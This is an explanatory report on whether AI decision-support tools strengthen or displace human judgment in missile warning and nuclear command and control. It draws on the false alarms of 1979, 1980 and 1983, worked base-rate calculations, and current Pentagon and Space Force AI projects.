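# Whether AI can strengthen human judgment in high-stakes military decisions

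## What counts as strengthening human judgment

A military decision-support system is software that gives a person information, warnings or recommendations and leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s. The newer ones learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Militaries are using or building them for intelligence analysis, choosing targets and early warning. Early warning uses satellites, radars and staff to detect a missile attack and assess whether it is real.

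It is easiest to examine whether this software strengthens human judgment by looking at one person, such as an officer on watch in a warning centre. A screen shows what may be a missile launch, the software rates it as probably real, and the officer has a few minutes to tell a superior what to believe. The officer has to decide how much weight to give the rating. Relying on it entirely would carry any fault in the software into the officer's judgment, but ignoring it would make the software useless during a real launch, when it is most needed. The officer also knows things the software may not, such as how tense relations are that week and how often this sensor has misfired.

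### What the software does

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places these systems in a scheme by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, in which a commander repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. Most of the software's work falls under observing and orienting. Image-recognition models pick out tanks or aircraft in sensor feeds, other models search phone calls and social media posts, and fusion software merges the results into one picture, which a language model can turn into a briefing. Some systems also help with deciding by generating possible courses of action and ranking them.

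MetaConstellation, made by the US software company Palantir, mostly processes intelligence. It combines satellite, radar and ship-tracking data, notifies users when a condition they set is met, and takes questions in plain English. Israel's Lavender comes closer to making the decision. According to reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts, it scores individuals from their phone metadata, social media connections and changes of address, and ranks them as possible targets. The Maven Smart System, which US forces use in targeting, is another system of this kind.

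Unlike decision-support software, autonomous weapons select and attack targets with no human input at the time. Simple ones, such as missiles that home in on radars, have existed for decades. For Wood and colleagues, the main worry about such a weapon is whether it works reliably and predictably. Decision support raises a further worry about the person using it, because the way software frames a choice can shape the answer, and a ranked list makes it easy to hand the software a decision about who might live or die.

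A common reply is that a human is in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) gives the phrase a more demanding sense, in which the human is the authoritative and morally responsible decision-maker on lethal force. A person who clicks "approve" on everything meets the first definition but arguably not the second. Much of the dispute over military decision support concerns the difference between the two.

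### From satellite to president

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and communications through which leaders receive warnings, make decisions and give orders about nuclear weapons. In the American system, which is the best documented, the warning chain starts with infrared satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained to the US Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* that sunlight and other natural phenomena can look similar. The designers therefore had to make the system sensitive enough to miss nothing without overwhelming its operators with irrelevant detections. Ground radars then provide a cross-check based on different physics, since they track a solid object and not a heat source.

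In 1980, command posts conferred in up to three stages when the data looked threatening or ambiguous. Duty officers first held a missile display conference. If the commander of North American air defence saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third stage, a missile attack conference, would have added the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, on top of 3,703 routine ones. Four threat assessment conferences followed in that period, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

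Those counts illustrate a base rate, which is how likely an event is before new evidence arrives. None of the 147 possible threats was an actual attack.

Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst and former missile launch officer, set out a more recent timeline for Russian land-based missiles in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the rocket plume and send the data to the warning teams |
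| By 4 | The teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4 to 9 | At medium or high confidence, staff notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president takes updates and deliberates |
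| 17 to 22 | The president gives an order, the Pentagon transmits it, and crews authenticate it |
| 22 to 27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The officer with the screen comes in at about the four-minute mark, and software is used then and at several later points. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe programs that merge raw sensor feeds and characterise the threat, programs that show leaders their options and the consequences, and programs that compose the launch message once a human has decided. The president's choice, which the 2024 US-China statement reserves for human control, comes after software has done a good deal of processing.

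Saltini and colleagues write that the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat. But on Blair's timeline, the president may already be on the line when the ground radars report, so the early minutes of the briefing could rely on satellites alone.

Estimates of the president's share of the half hour vary, depending on how much time goes to ruling out a false alarm beforehand and to launching afterwards. Blair allows about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, cites analysts who put it at less than ten, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, arrives at two or three at best. Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in half the time, leaving less time for every step.

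All of these numbers apply only if the president wants to fire the land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, so the deadline depends on policy as well as physics. The Congressional Research Service points out that a president can also wait, since bombers can leave their bases early and missiles on submarines might survive an attack.

How much a warning should be believed also depends on what its makers tuned it for. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command manual that divides warning into three jobs: detection (finding a launch against background noise), discrimination (working out whether it threatens anyone of concern to the United States) and notification (telling the command centres). According to the manual, operators can trade performance against the rate of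 false reports in each job, but can never reduce that rate to zero. For short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders prefer a fast warning and accept more false ones. For an attack on North America, warnings must be "unambiguous", and Hayes finds the manual's frequent use of that word striking and possibly delusional. In peacetime, an operator of the regional system must also act twice before a warning message goes out. The site commander may cut that to one action in a crisis, so the human check can be weaker when the stakes are higher.

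### Four outcomes of advice

Advice is right or wrong, and the person follows it or rejects it. In a warning centre the combinations look like this:

- Right and followed: missiles are coming, the software gives warning, and the officer passes the warning on.
- Right and rejected: missiles are coming, and the officer dismisses the warning as a glitch.
- Wrong and followed: nothing is coming, and the officer reports an attack. An officer who trusts a blank screen during a real attack makes the same kind of error.
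- Wrong and rejected: nothing is coming, and the officer says so, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or relying on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. It leads people to follow wrong advice, but not everyone who follows wrong advice is biased, since an officer with no evidence against the advice has made a reasonable mistake. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, or trusting the machine less than an equally good human source.

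Calibrated reliance means following advice as often as its accuracy in the present conditions warrants. Conditions matter because a system that did well in tests may do badly in fog, against decoys or in a war unlike its training data. The warranted rate of following advice can also differ from the rate at which the advice is right. Suppose advice on a yes-or-no question is right 75% of the time and the officer has no other information. Always following it gives the right answer 75% of the time, but following it on a random three-quarters of occasions gives the right answer only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rejecting advice helps only when the officer has some way of telling which advice is bad.

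How often people follow an AI's recommendations is a poor measure of how well they decide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right on two of three yes-or-no decisions and people follow it on two of the three. A person who follows both correct recommendations and overrides the wrong one gets all three decisions right, while a person who follows the wrong one and only one of the correct ones gets just one right.

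It is hard to teach people to tell good advice from bad by improving the display. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which a system's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only the system's overall verdict followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of trials. When they saw a separate verdict for each type of data, plus explanations, they did so in 66.9%. They would have scored 75% by following every recommendation. The improvement came from participants following the system's advice more often, and they got no better at spotting its mistakes.

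Reliance on AI is harder to measure in real incidents than in experiments. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures it by recording a person's answer before and after the AI's advice. It excludes trials in which the person already agreed with the AI, because they may not have relied on the advice. An officer on watch seldom writes down an answer before looking at the screen, so after a disaster investigators may know that the officer and the software were both wrong but not whether the officer's error came from relying on the software.

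### Three tests

Three questions separate software that supports judgment from software that displaces it:

1. Does the person with the AI decide better than the person alone?
2. Can the person still catch the machine's errors?
3. Does the person keep the time, skill and authority to say no?

The most direct measure compares a person working with AI to an unaided person. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers use this comparison instead of counting over-reliance. The comparison needs a sensible way of scoring errors. A crew that dismissed every alarm in 1979 and early 1980 would have been right about all 147 possible threats but useless for warning of a real attack. An average score also doesn't show that a missed attack and a false report of one are both catastrophic.

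A person and a machine can also do well together because the machine is good and the person merely agrees with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls that compliance and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. This is why it matters whether the person catches the machine's errors. To catch one, a person needs something to check the advice against, such as a second sensor or the claim's provenance, a record of its sources and their age. An officer given a confident summary without provenance has very little to check it against.

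An officer who could in principle spot an error in the software's output may have only thirty seconds to do so, or may have lost the ability to do the task unaided because a machine usually does it, which is called deskilling. A skilled officer may also lack effective authority to reject the output, if procedure requires passing it on or if a rejection needs a written justification and an approval does not.

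### The case for support and the case against it

Supporters point out that human analysts have more data than they can read and little time to do it. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that a model can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse more of the data, which could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine sensor readings in ways that reduce false alarms and confirm real threats sooner. They report that General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, called AI central to modernising nuclear command and control while insisting that human judgment remain final. Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, suggests in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that software could also train people to make better decisions, well away from the moment of attack,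 for example by helping them notice and manage their emotions.

Critics doubt that the person will stay in charge in practice. Messmer, who sees the benefits, also warns that neural networks are hard to explain and that operators may lack the time or information to challenge them. She adds that hardly any data from nuclear crises exists to train them on, so a model trained on other crises could misread a nuclear one. Greipl, in an essay for the Lieber Institute, argues that people under pressure tend to trust technology uncritically, and that an officer is likely to miss an error that matches what he or she already believes. Mandatory time for reflection may help, but probably will not be enough. On this view, officers who habitually agree with the software also lose the skill needed to disagree with it. Critics also worry that if both sides in a confrontation use software to react faster,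 they may use the minutes saved to act sooner instead of thinking longer. That would increase the risk of escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that can happen without either side intending it.

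## The nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Supporters and critics of AI in early warning cite the same few incidents, in which a warning system reported a nuclear attack that was not happening. Supporters think better software would have exposed the mistake sooner, while critics doubt that anything except a human would have exposed it. The computers of the time followed hand-written rules, so how an AI would have performed is hypothetical. But enough is known about the failures to determine what information an AI would have needed.

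A false alarm can begin at a sensor or later in the warning chain. Of the four threat assessment conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted, two began with real objects. In October 1979, a radar tracked an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a missile launch. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands area in training, and one seemed at first to threaten North America. The other two alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980, began in the computers while the sensors detected nothing.

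### Exercise data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, worked from a bunker inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers automatically passed the warning to other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles.

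In 1979, a test scenario entered NORAD's live warning display. Staff could not tell at first that it was fake, and they began the procedures for responding to a mass raid. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the incident to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House cover note.

Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon doubted the warning within sixty seconds. They received data from some of the sensors directly, without going through NORAD's computers. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them detected none. NORAD's own staff noticed inconsistencies after about a minute, and the threat assessment conference judged the warning false in under six minutes.

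Other accounts differ on the timing. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's all-clear at eight minutes. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off in the meantime, without the president aboard. A later National Security Archive headline states that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", but Brown and the Air Force history report the opposite.

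How far the nuclear forces reacted is also unclear. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing mentally to launch. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) adds that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft was activated and no US nuclear force went on higher alert. His memo dates from the same month, but he had an obvious interest in reassuring the president.

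NORAD's investigators never established that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, as newspapers had reported. After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), the NORAD commander, wrote that they could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. By then, Brown had forbidden anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning. NORAD later moved its software testing to a separate site at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by GAO, Congress's auditing arm.

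The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases in which test data passed as real before that site was ready. On 5 March a radar's computer wrongly identified a simulated target as real. On 6 March an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data down the line as genuine. Staff recognised both errors almost at once. Everyone involved in the second test had been given 72 hours' notice and was on an open voice line, so they could readily explain what appeared on their screens.

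Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks an AI would not have done as well as people did in November 1979. He argues that an AI that merged all the early-warning data would almost certainly have judged the attack real. A realistic exercise contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so recognizing it as an exercise takes someone who can look beyond the data.

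That holds for an AI fed by NORAD's computers. But the exercise data had not reached the sensors, so an AI connected directly to the satellites and radars could have found that they showed no attack while the screens showed many missiles. A short conventional program could have done the same without AI. Lin's point is stronger when an exercise enters the system at the sensor, as the simulated target did on 5 March. The raw data would then match the screen, and to recognize the test an AI would need to know the test schedule or be able to ask someone who did.

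### A failed chip, June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. The staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Strategic Air Command still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, less than two minutes after the first display.

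The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the rest of the sequence. After six minutes, the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater write that by then every command post believed the data were wrong, and that the officer wanted to end the incident by making sure everyone knew it. But calling the conference set off a standard precaution, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert ended after 33 minutes.

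The officers had three reasons for disbelief, as Hart and Goldwater learned from Air Force staff:

- The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
- The numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

The fault was in a device that composed NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and began randomly changing some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no missiles, and NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending.

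After the 3 June alarm, engineers added a "software trap" to catch the fault if it came back, according to the declassified talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*. They then ran the computers in the same configuration to reproduce it. The fault came back on 6 June, but the trap didn't identify it immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD quickly declared that it had no confidence in the displays, and this alert lasted 17 minutes.

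The June alarms suit AI better than any other case here. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) suggests that AI could help detect faulty equipment by looking for unusual patterns in sensor readings, and considers this especially useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. The June count was highly unusual, jumping from 2 to 200 to 2,020 and differing between command posts.

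It is less clear what AI would have added. NORAD fixed the problem by conventional means: a program that compared each outgoing message with the data used to create it, a screen showing what the other command posts were receiving, and a line-check message that no longer looked like an attack. The software trap's failure is also a warning, because engineers had written it for this exact fault only days earlier.

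An AI's assessment might not have kept the bomber crews in their quarters either. Strategic Air Command started engines even when it knew the data was ambiguous, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape. Afterwards, it told its duty officer to first compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data in most conditions. This instruction addressed the unnecessary engine starts without new software for judging attacks.

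Brown told Carter that "human safeguards" had worked well. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought this confidence was misplaced. He argued that if the false data had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis, nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done worse.

Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed. If they had fired them on the morning of 3 June instead, the officers would have lost their best reason to doubt the warning, which was that the sensors had detected nothing.

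### Petrov and the autumn sun, September 1983

The Soviet alarm came from a sensor. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Oko satellite system reported a handful of missiles coming from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge that night, in a bunker south of Moscow. Forden and colleagues explain that tensions were high because the United States was planning to put Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe, and that a forthcoming NATO exercise was a particular concern.

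Oko's satellites viewed the Earth at a glancing angle so that a rocket's hot exhaust would stand out against dark space. The designers chose that angle partly to avoid confusing missiles with natural phenomena. But that night, as Gizmodo describes, the satellite, the sun and the American missile fields lined up, and the satellite registered reflected sunlight as rocket exhaust.

Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he wasn't certain. American officers wrote memos within days of their alarms, but accounts of Petrov's thinking rest largely on what he said years later. In these accounts, he had three main reasons for his judgment, some better than others.

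Petrov had been trained to expect an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles. The small number reported was strong evidence of a false alarm if he was right about American plans, but an attack could also begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. Soviet leaders feared such a strike enough to build a special system for retaliating after one.

He also distrusted the satellites, and had reason to. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's programs, and the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He took shifts in the bunker to keep track of how it was working. Another officer might have had much less reason to doubt what the screen showed.

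Finally, the ground radars detected nothing. Physics Today notes that these more reliable radars would not have picked up real missiles until minutes later. Petrov could therefore infer very little from them in the first minutes, because they would have detected nothing during a real attack too. The lack of detections became good evidence of a false alarm only once the missiles should have come into view. In November 1979, the lack of detections by American radars was stronger evidence, because the display showed missiles that the radars should already have been tracking.

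An AI trained to recognise launches might have done badly here. Agahi describes a proposed check that compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. This check could have caught the error if the sunlight differed enough from a rocket plume in brightness, colour or movement. But the alarm came a few days after the autumn equinox, in Oko's first autumn in service, so a model trained on the system's operational record would have had no earlier example of that alignment. It could easily have classified the unfamiliar light as a missile with high confidence, because that was the closest category it had been trained on.

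Some kinds of software could still have helped. Because the positions of the sun and the satellite are predictable, a program could have warned that the satellite was pointed towards sunlit cloud near the missile fields. A model could also have flagged the signal as unlike anything in its training data. Either message would have given Petrov a reason for caution without identifying the cause of the signal.

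### What an alarm is worth

How much a second opinion should change an officer's mind depends on how likely an attack was before the warning, and on whether the second opinion can go wrong in the same way as the first. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much each matters.

Suppose that in peacetime an attack comes on 1 day in 100,000, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm per 1,000 days. Over 100,000 days, it will produce about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 true alarms. Even with a sensor this accurate, an alarm therefore means only about a 1% chance of attack.

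Suppose an AI also checks each alarm, confirming 98% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms. It would then confirm 5 of the 100 false alarms and an expected 0.97 real ones, so the chance of attack after a confirmation would be 0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 5), or about 16%. After a rejection, the chance would fall to about 1 in 4,800.

The 5% is the most important figure, and it must come from cases that fooled the sensor. An AI could be 95% accurate on ordinary test data and still misread the sunlight that misled the satellite, especially if it used the same satellite's images. If the AI shares the sensor's blind spots and confirms 80% of the false alarms, its confirmation raises the chance of attack from 1% to only about 1.2%.

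In a severe crisis, the base rate might be 1 attack in 100 days. The sensor and the AI are the same as before.

| What the officer knows | Chance of attack in peacetime | Chance of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 1% | 91% |
| Independent AI confirms | 16% | 99.5% |
| Independent AI rejects | 1 in 4,800 | 17% |
| AI with shared blind spots confirms | 1.2% | 92% |
| AI with shared blind spots rejects | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

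If an independent AI rejects a missile warning in peacetime, the warning is almost certainly false, but in a crisis the same rejection leaves about a one-in-six chance that missiles are coming. The equipment is the same, but the political context has raised the base rate of attack a thousandfold, which shifts the odds far more than the AI's confirmation does. Agahi makes the related point that AI may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a real threat.

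Nobody can measure the base rate of attack in a crisis. If one adviser puts it at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 1,000, the first should read the same alarm as a 91% chance of attack and the second as about 50%. Humans have more context than a sensor does, but they can also misjudge it. Wright thinks low tension helped officers to doubt the warning in November 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan seven weeks later, and officers might have been more fearful if they had seen the same warning then.

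The right response to a 17% chance of attack depends on how bad each mistake would be. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. If the United States dismissed a real attack, it could lose its land-based missiles, the bombers still on the ground and much of its command system. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts, leaving the country dependent on whatever had taken off in time.

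Even at a 91% chance of attack, or odds of about 10 to 1, launching makes sense only if starting a war by mistake is less than ten times as bad as waiting during a real attack. Wright argues that waiting is less harmful than it seems, because most of the warheads were at sea. When he wrote in 2015, there were 1,050 on submarines and 450 on land.

Less drastic precautions make sense at much lower odds of a real attack. Hart and Goldwater called starting the bombers' engines prudent because it is a small step and easy to undo. It still carries some risk, because the other side may see the preparations and respond. In 1980, reporters asked whether an American alert could set off a chain reaction with Soviet warning officers, and a US defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

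Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let frequent false alarms cause "a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who handled the false data so well in June could have coped with a real attack that followed it, since the aftermath had been confused. The danger that false alarms will weaken the response to a real attack is probably the best argument for an AI check. By removing most false alarms, the check could make officers readier to believe the remaining alarms. But it would also reject 2% of the real attacks that the sensor detected, and officers who were used to it being right would have little reason to review those rejections.

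### A machine in Petrov's place

*AI In The Line Of Fire* lists the alarms of 1979 and 1983 as evidence that human judgment is irreplaceable, and adds that if AI had governed these moments, "outcomes might have been tragically different". People often make a stronger claim about 1983, that a machine in Petrov's place would have started a nuclear war.

A machine that passed on Oko's warning would have made things worse, but several more things would have had to go wrong before a war started. Petrov's superiors would have had to believe a new system's report of a handful of missiles, and keep believing it when radars detected nothing. The leadership would then have had to order a launch before any warhead landed, although the Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards.

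*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) makes the first of those steps look less likely. The Soviet warning system's main job was to detect a massive attack, and nuclear command and control never relied on it to detect isolated launches. A report of a few missiles was therefore a weak basis for a launch order. Podvig also explains that some danger remained, because launching on warning leaves so little time that the procedures have to be almost automatic, with little chance to correct an error. Tension in 1983 might have made the leadership less patient than its plans assumed.

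The Soviet Union later built a partly automatic retaliation system called Perimeter. According to the National Security Archive, it could launch under conditions such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, though a few officers in a deep bunker were still involved. A false alarm caused by sunlight on a satellite's sensor would not have met those conditions.

The actions of a machine in Petrov's place would also have depended on its design. A simple rule could have matched his verdict by withholding any warning of fewer than, for example, fifty missiles until radar confirmed it. The same rule would have withheld warning of a real but small attack. His distrust of Oko would have been harder to program. Designers who knew how unreliable the satellites were could have programmed the machine to discount their data, but the people who put Oko into service early might not have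 wanted to.

An AI that advised Petrov raises different problems, because he would still have made the report. It could have helped by showing him where the sun was, how often this satellite had given false alarms, and when the radars should first detect a real missile. A bare verdict of "attack" would have been less useful. If the AI had based it on the same satellite images, it should barely have changed his mind, but it would have looked like independent evidence that the attack was real.

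His superiors would have been in a worse position to judge it. A report reading "satellite warning, confirmed by AI" sounds like two sources, and they might not have known that both relied on the same images. In the peacetime example, they could have mistaken a 1.2% chance of attack for a 16% chance. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects this kind of false confidence to spread as AI enters the systems that inform nuclear decisions. Leaders may not realise that AI has shaped what they are reading, and in a real crisis they may have no time to ask.

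They also could not have counted on checking the AI's reasoning, because people don't normally know it, as *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes. Petrov knew Oko's software well enough to suspect it. It is impossible to say whether he would have overruled a newer, less transparent program as readily, but researchers have since run survey experiments that put other people in a similar position.

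## AI in missile warning today

By October 2026, the US Space Force had retired the last of its Defense Support Program satellites, the series that watched for Soviet launches during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the service is preparing a new warning network. The new network will produce much more data. One part of it could have as many as 100 satellites in low orbit, according to SpaceNews. Agahi describes today's systems as semi-automated, meaning that they detect and track possible launches and human operators interpret the detections. The Pentagon now wants AI to help with that interpretation.

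### Combining the data

The most detailed public description of what the Pentagon wants is DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. DIU, the Defense Innovation Unit, is the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies. It gave them until 24 September 2026 to propose AI software that would merge:

- live video and satellite imagery
- radar and other sensor feeds
- geospatial data
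- classified intelligence reports

DIU says information about space and missile threats is scattered and existing tools have trouble distinguishing objects that are close together. The new software must display incoming data, or make it available to queries, within 5 seconds of arrival and preferably within 2. It should also attribute events to particular countries or weapons and keep its models of those weapons' performance up to date.

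Some of the requirements would help an officer check the software. Alerts must come with confidence scores, visible reasoning and a record of where their data came from. With such a record, the staff at Strategic Air Command might have seen in June 1980 that no sensor had supplied the missile count on their screen.

A confidence score is useful only if it is accurate, meaning that about 90% of the alerts scored at 90% turn out to be real. DIU requires companies to document their models and training data for the government to evaluate. But it lists the ability to validate a model against representative operational cases as a "differentiator", an optional capability that gives a bidder an advantage.

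DIU also wants the software to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". This is in tension with the request for transparency, because an officer could trace such a pattern back to its sources and still have no good way to judge whether the software interprets it correctly.

People would see the output on displays, and other machines would receive it as data. DIU wants alerts that can support an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or an automated workflow. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts unless the person steps in. The same tool could advise an officer or trigger other software without anyone's approval. DIU does not specify which tasks would use which arrangement.

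The project description doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, says the tool would help missile-defence crews decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors. Automation is easier to justify there, because firing an interceptor in response to a false alarm is a far smaller mistake than retaliating over one. Agahi, however, treats the project as part of the modernisation of nuclear warning. Nuclear warning relies on the same kinds of satellite and radar data, which suggests that the tool's alerts could reach the people who assess a nuclear attack.

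### Filtering out false tracks

An older, narrower project concerns false alarms from warning satellites, which detect many things that look a little like missiles. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, a Space Force announcement, puts the workload at more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, or five or six real events a month. These false alarms are tracks on an operator's screen and are much more routine than the alarms that brought commanders to the phone in 1979 and 1980.

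The defence company Northrop Grumman has been developing software for the Space Force called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. It learns from records of past events and uses dozens of features, such as speed, motion and altitude, to classify each new track as real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the software could have removed 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event. At the workload Sodders gives, that would leave operators about 1,300 tracks a month to examine, with about 240 false tracks for each real one.

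Sodders doesn't report how many of the tracks were real, which affects how reassuring the trial is. If the mix matched the normal workload, only about 83 were real. At 95% confidence, a perfect score on 83 cases is compatible with software that misses up to 3.5% of real events, or about two a year. That limit would be lower if the researchers included more real events.

It also matters whether operators still see the tracks that the software rejects. John Stengel, a Northrop director, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that the software would mark a doubtful track as probably not a missile but still show it to the operator. Sodders says the aim is to reduce the number of false events that operators see. Operators who see every track can catch the software's mistakes, but they save less work and may stop looking closely after months of correct labels. If the software hides the rejected tracks,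 nobody on shift can find a missile among them.

The Space Force planned to accept the software for operational use by early 2025, but it is unclear whether warning crews use it. In November 2026, Agahi was still writing about the benefits it would bring if it succeeded. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, has announced that another software system, FORGE, is delivering new infrared warning capabilities to crews in Colorado. Stengel expects the need for filtering to grow because more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

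### What American commanders want

American commanders have mostly asked for AI's help with tasks other than judging whether an attack is real. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports on a panel of officers who work on nuclear command and control. Major General Ty Neuman, of the Air Force command that runs the bombers and land-based missiles, called speed "probably the most critical thing" and wanted AI to choose the fastest and safest route for an order from the president to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict when equipment needs maintenance and to spot trends in cyberattacks.

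General Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, wanted his staff to be able to produce options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours if a president asked for a plan outside the prepared ones. He also wanted quicker reports on the state of his own forces.

His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, addresses early warning more directly. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he calls for combining space-based sensors with intelligence sources, and expects AI to flag signs of change long before an analyst could. If this works, it could gain far more time than faster processing after a launch, since preparations for an attack may be visible hours or days ahead. Correll added that the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into use.

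All of these officers insist that humans will stay in charge, but it isn't always clear how. Neuman says a human must stay in the loop to make sure the data is right, because AI is only as good as its data. Yet he wants AI to route messages because an operator can't tell which channels an enemy has compromised. To catch corrupted data, a person needs an independent source, such as officers had in 1979 and 1980.

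Cotton made a broader promise to the Senate in 2025. He said a human would be in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons (quoted in Hays, 2026, *On the Precipice*). An automated alert that shapes the president's briefing would seem to count as informing. If DIU's tool ever feeds into that briefing, someone will have to decide which of its automated workflows would break the promise.

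### How far each country has gone

Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, published in June, that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Paul Scharre led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. They mention continuing work on using AI to protect nuclear communications from cyberattack. DIU issued its notice three months later, so priorities may be shifting, but a request for proposals is only an early step toward a working system.

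Much less is public about Russia and China. The 2024 US-China statement on human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it leaves both countries free to use AI in software that warns leaders of an incoming attack. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) lists similar statements by France and the United Kingdom, but none by Russia.

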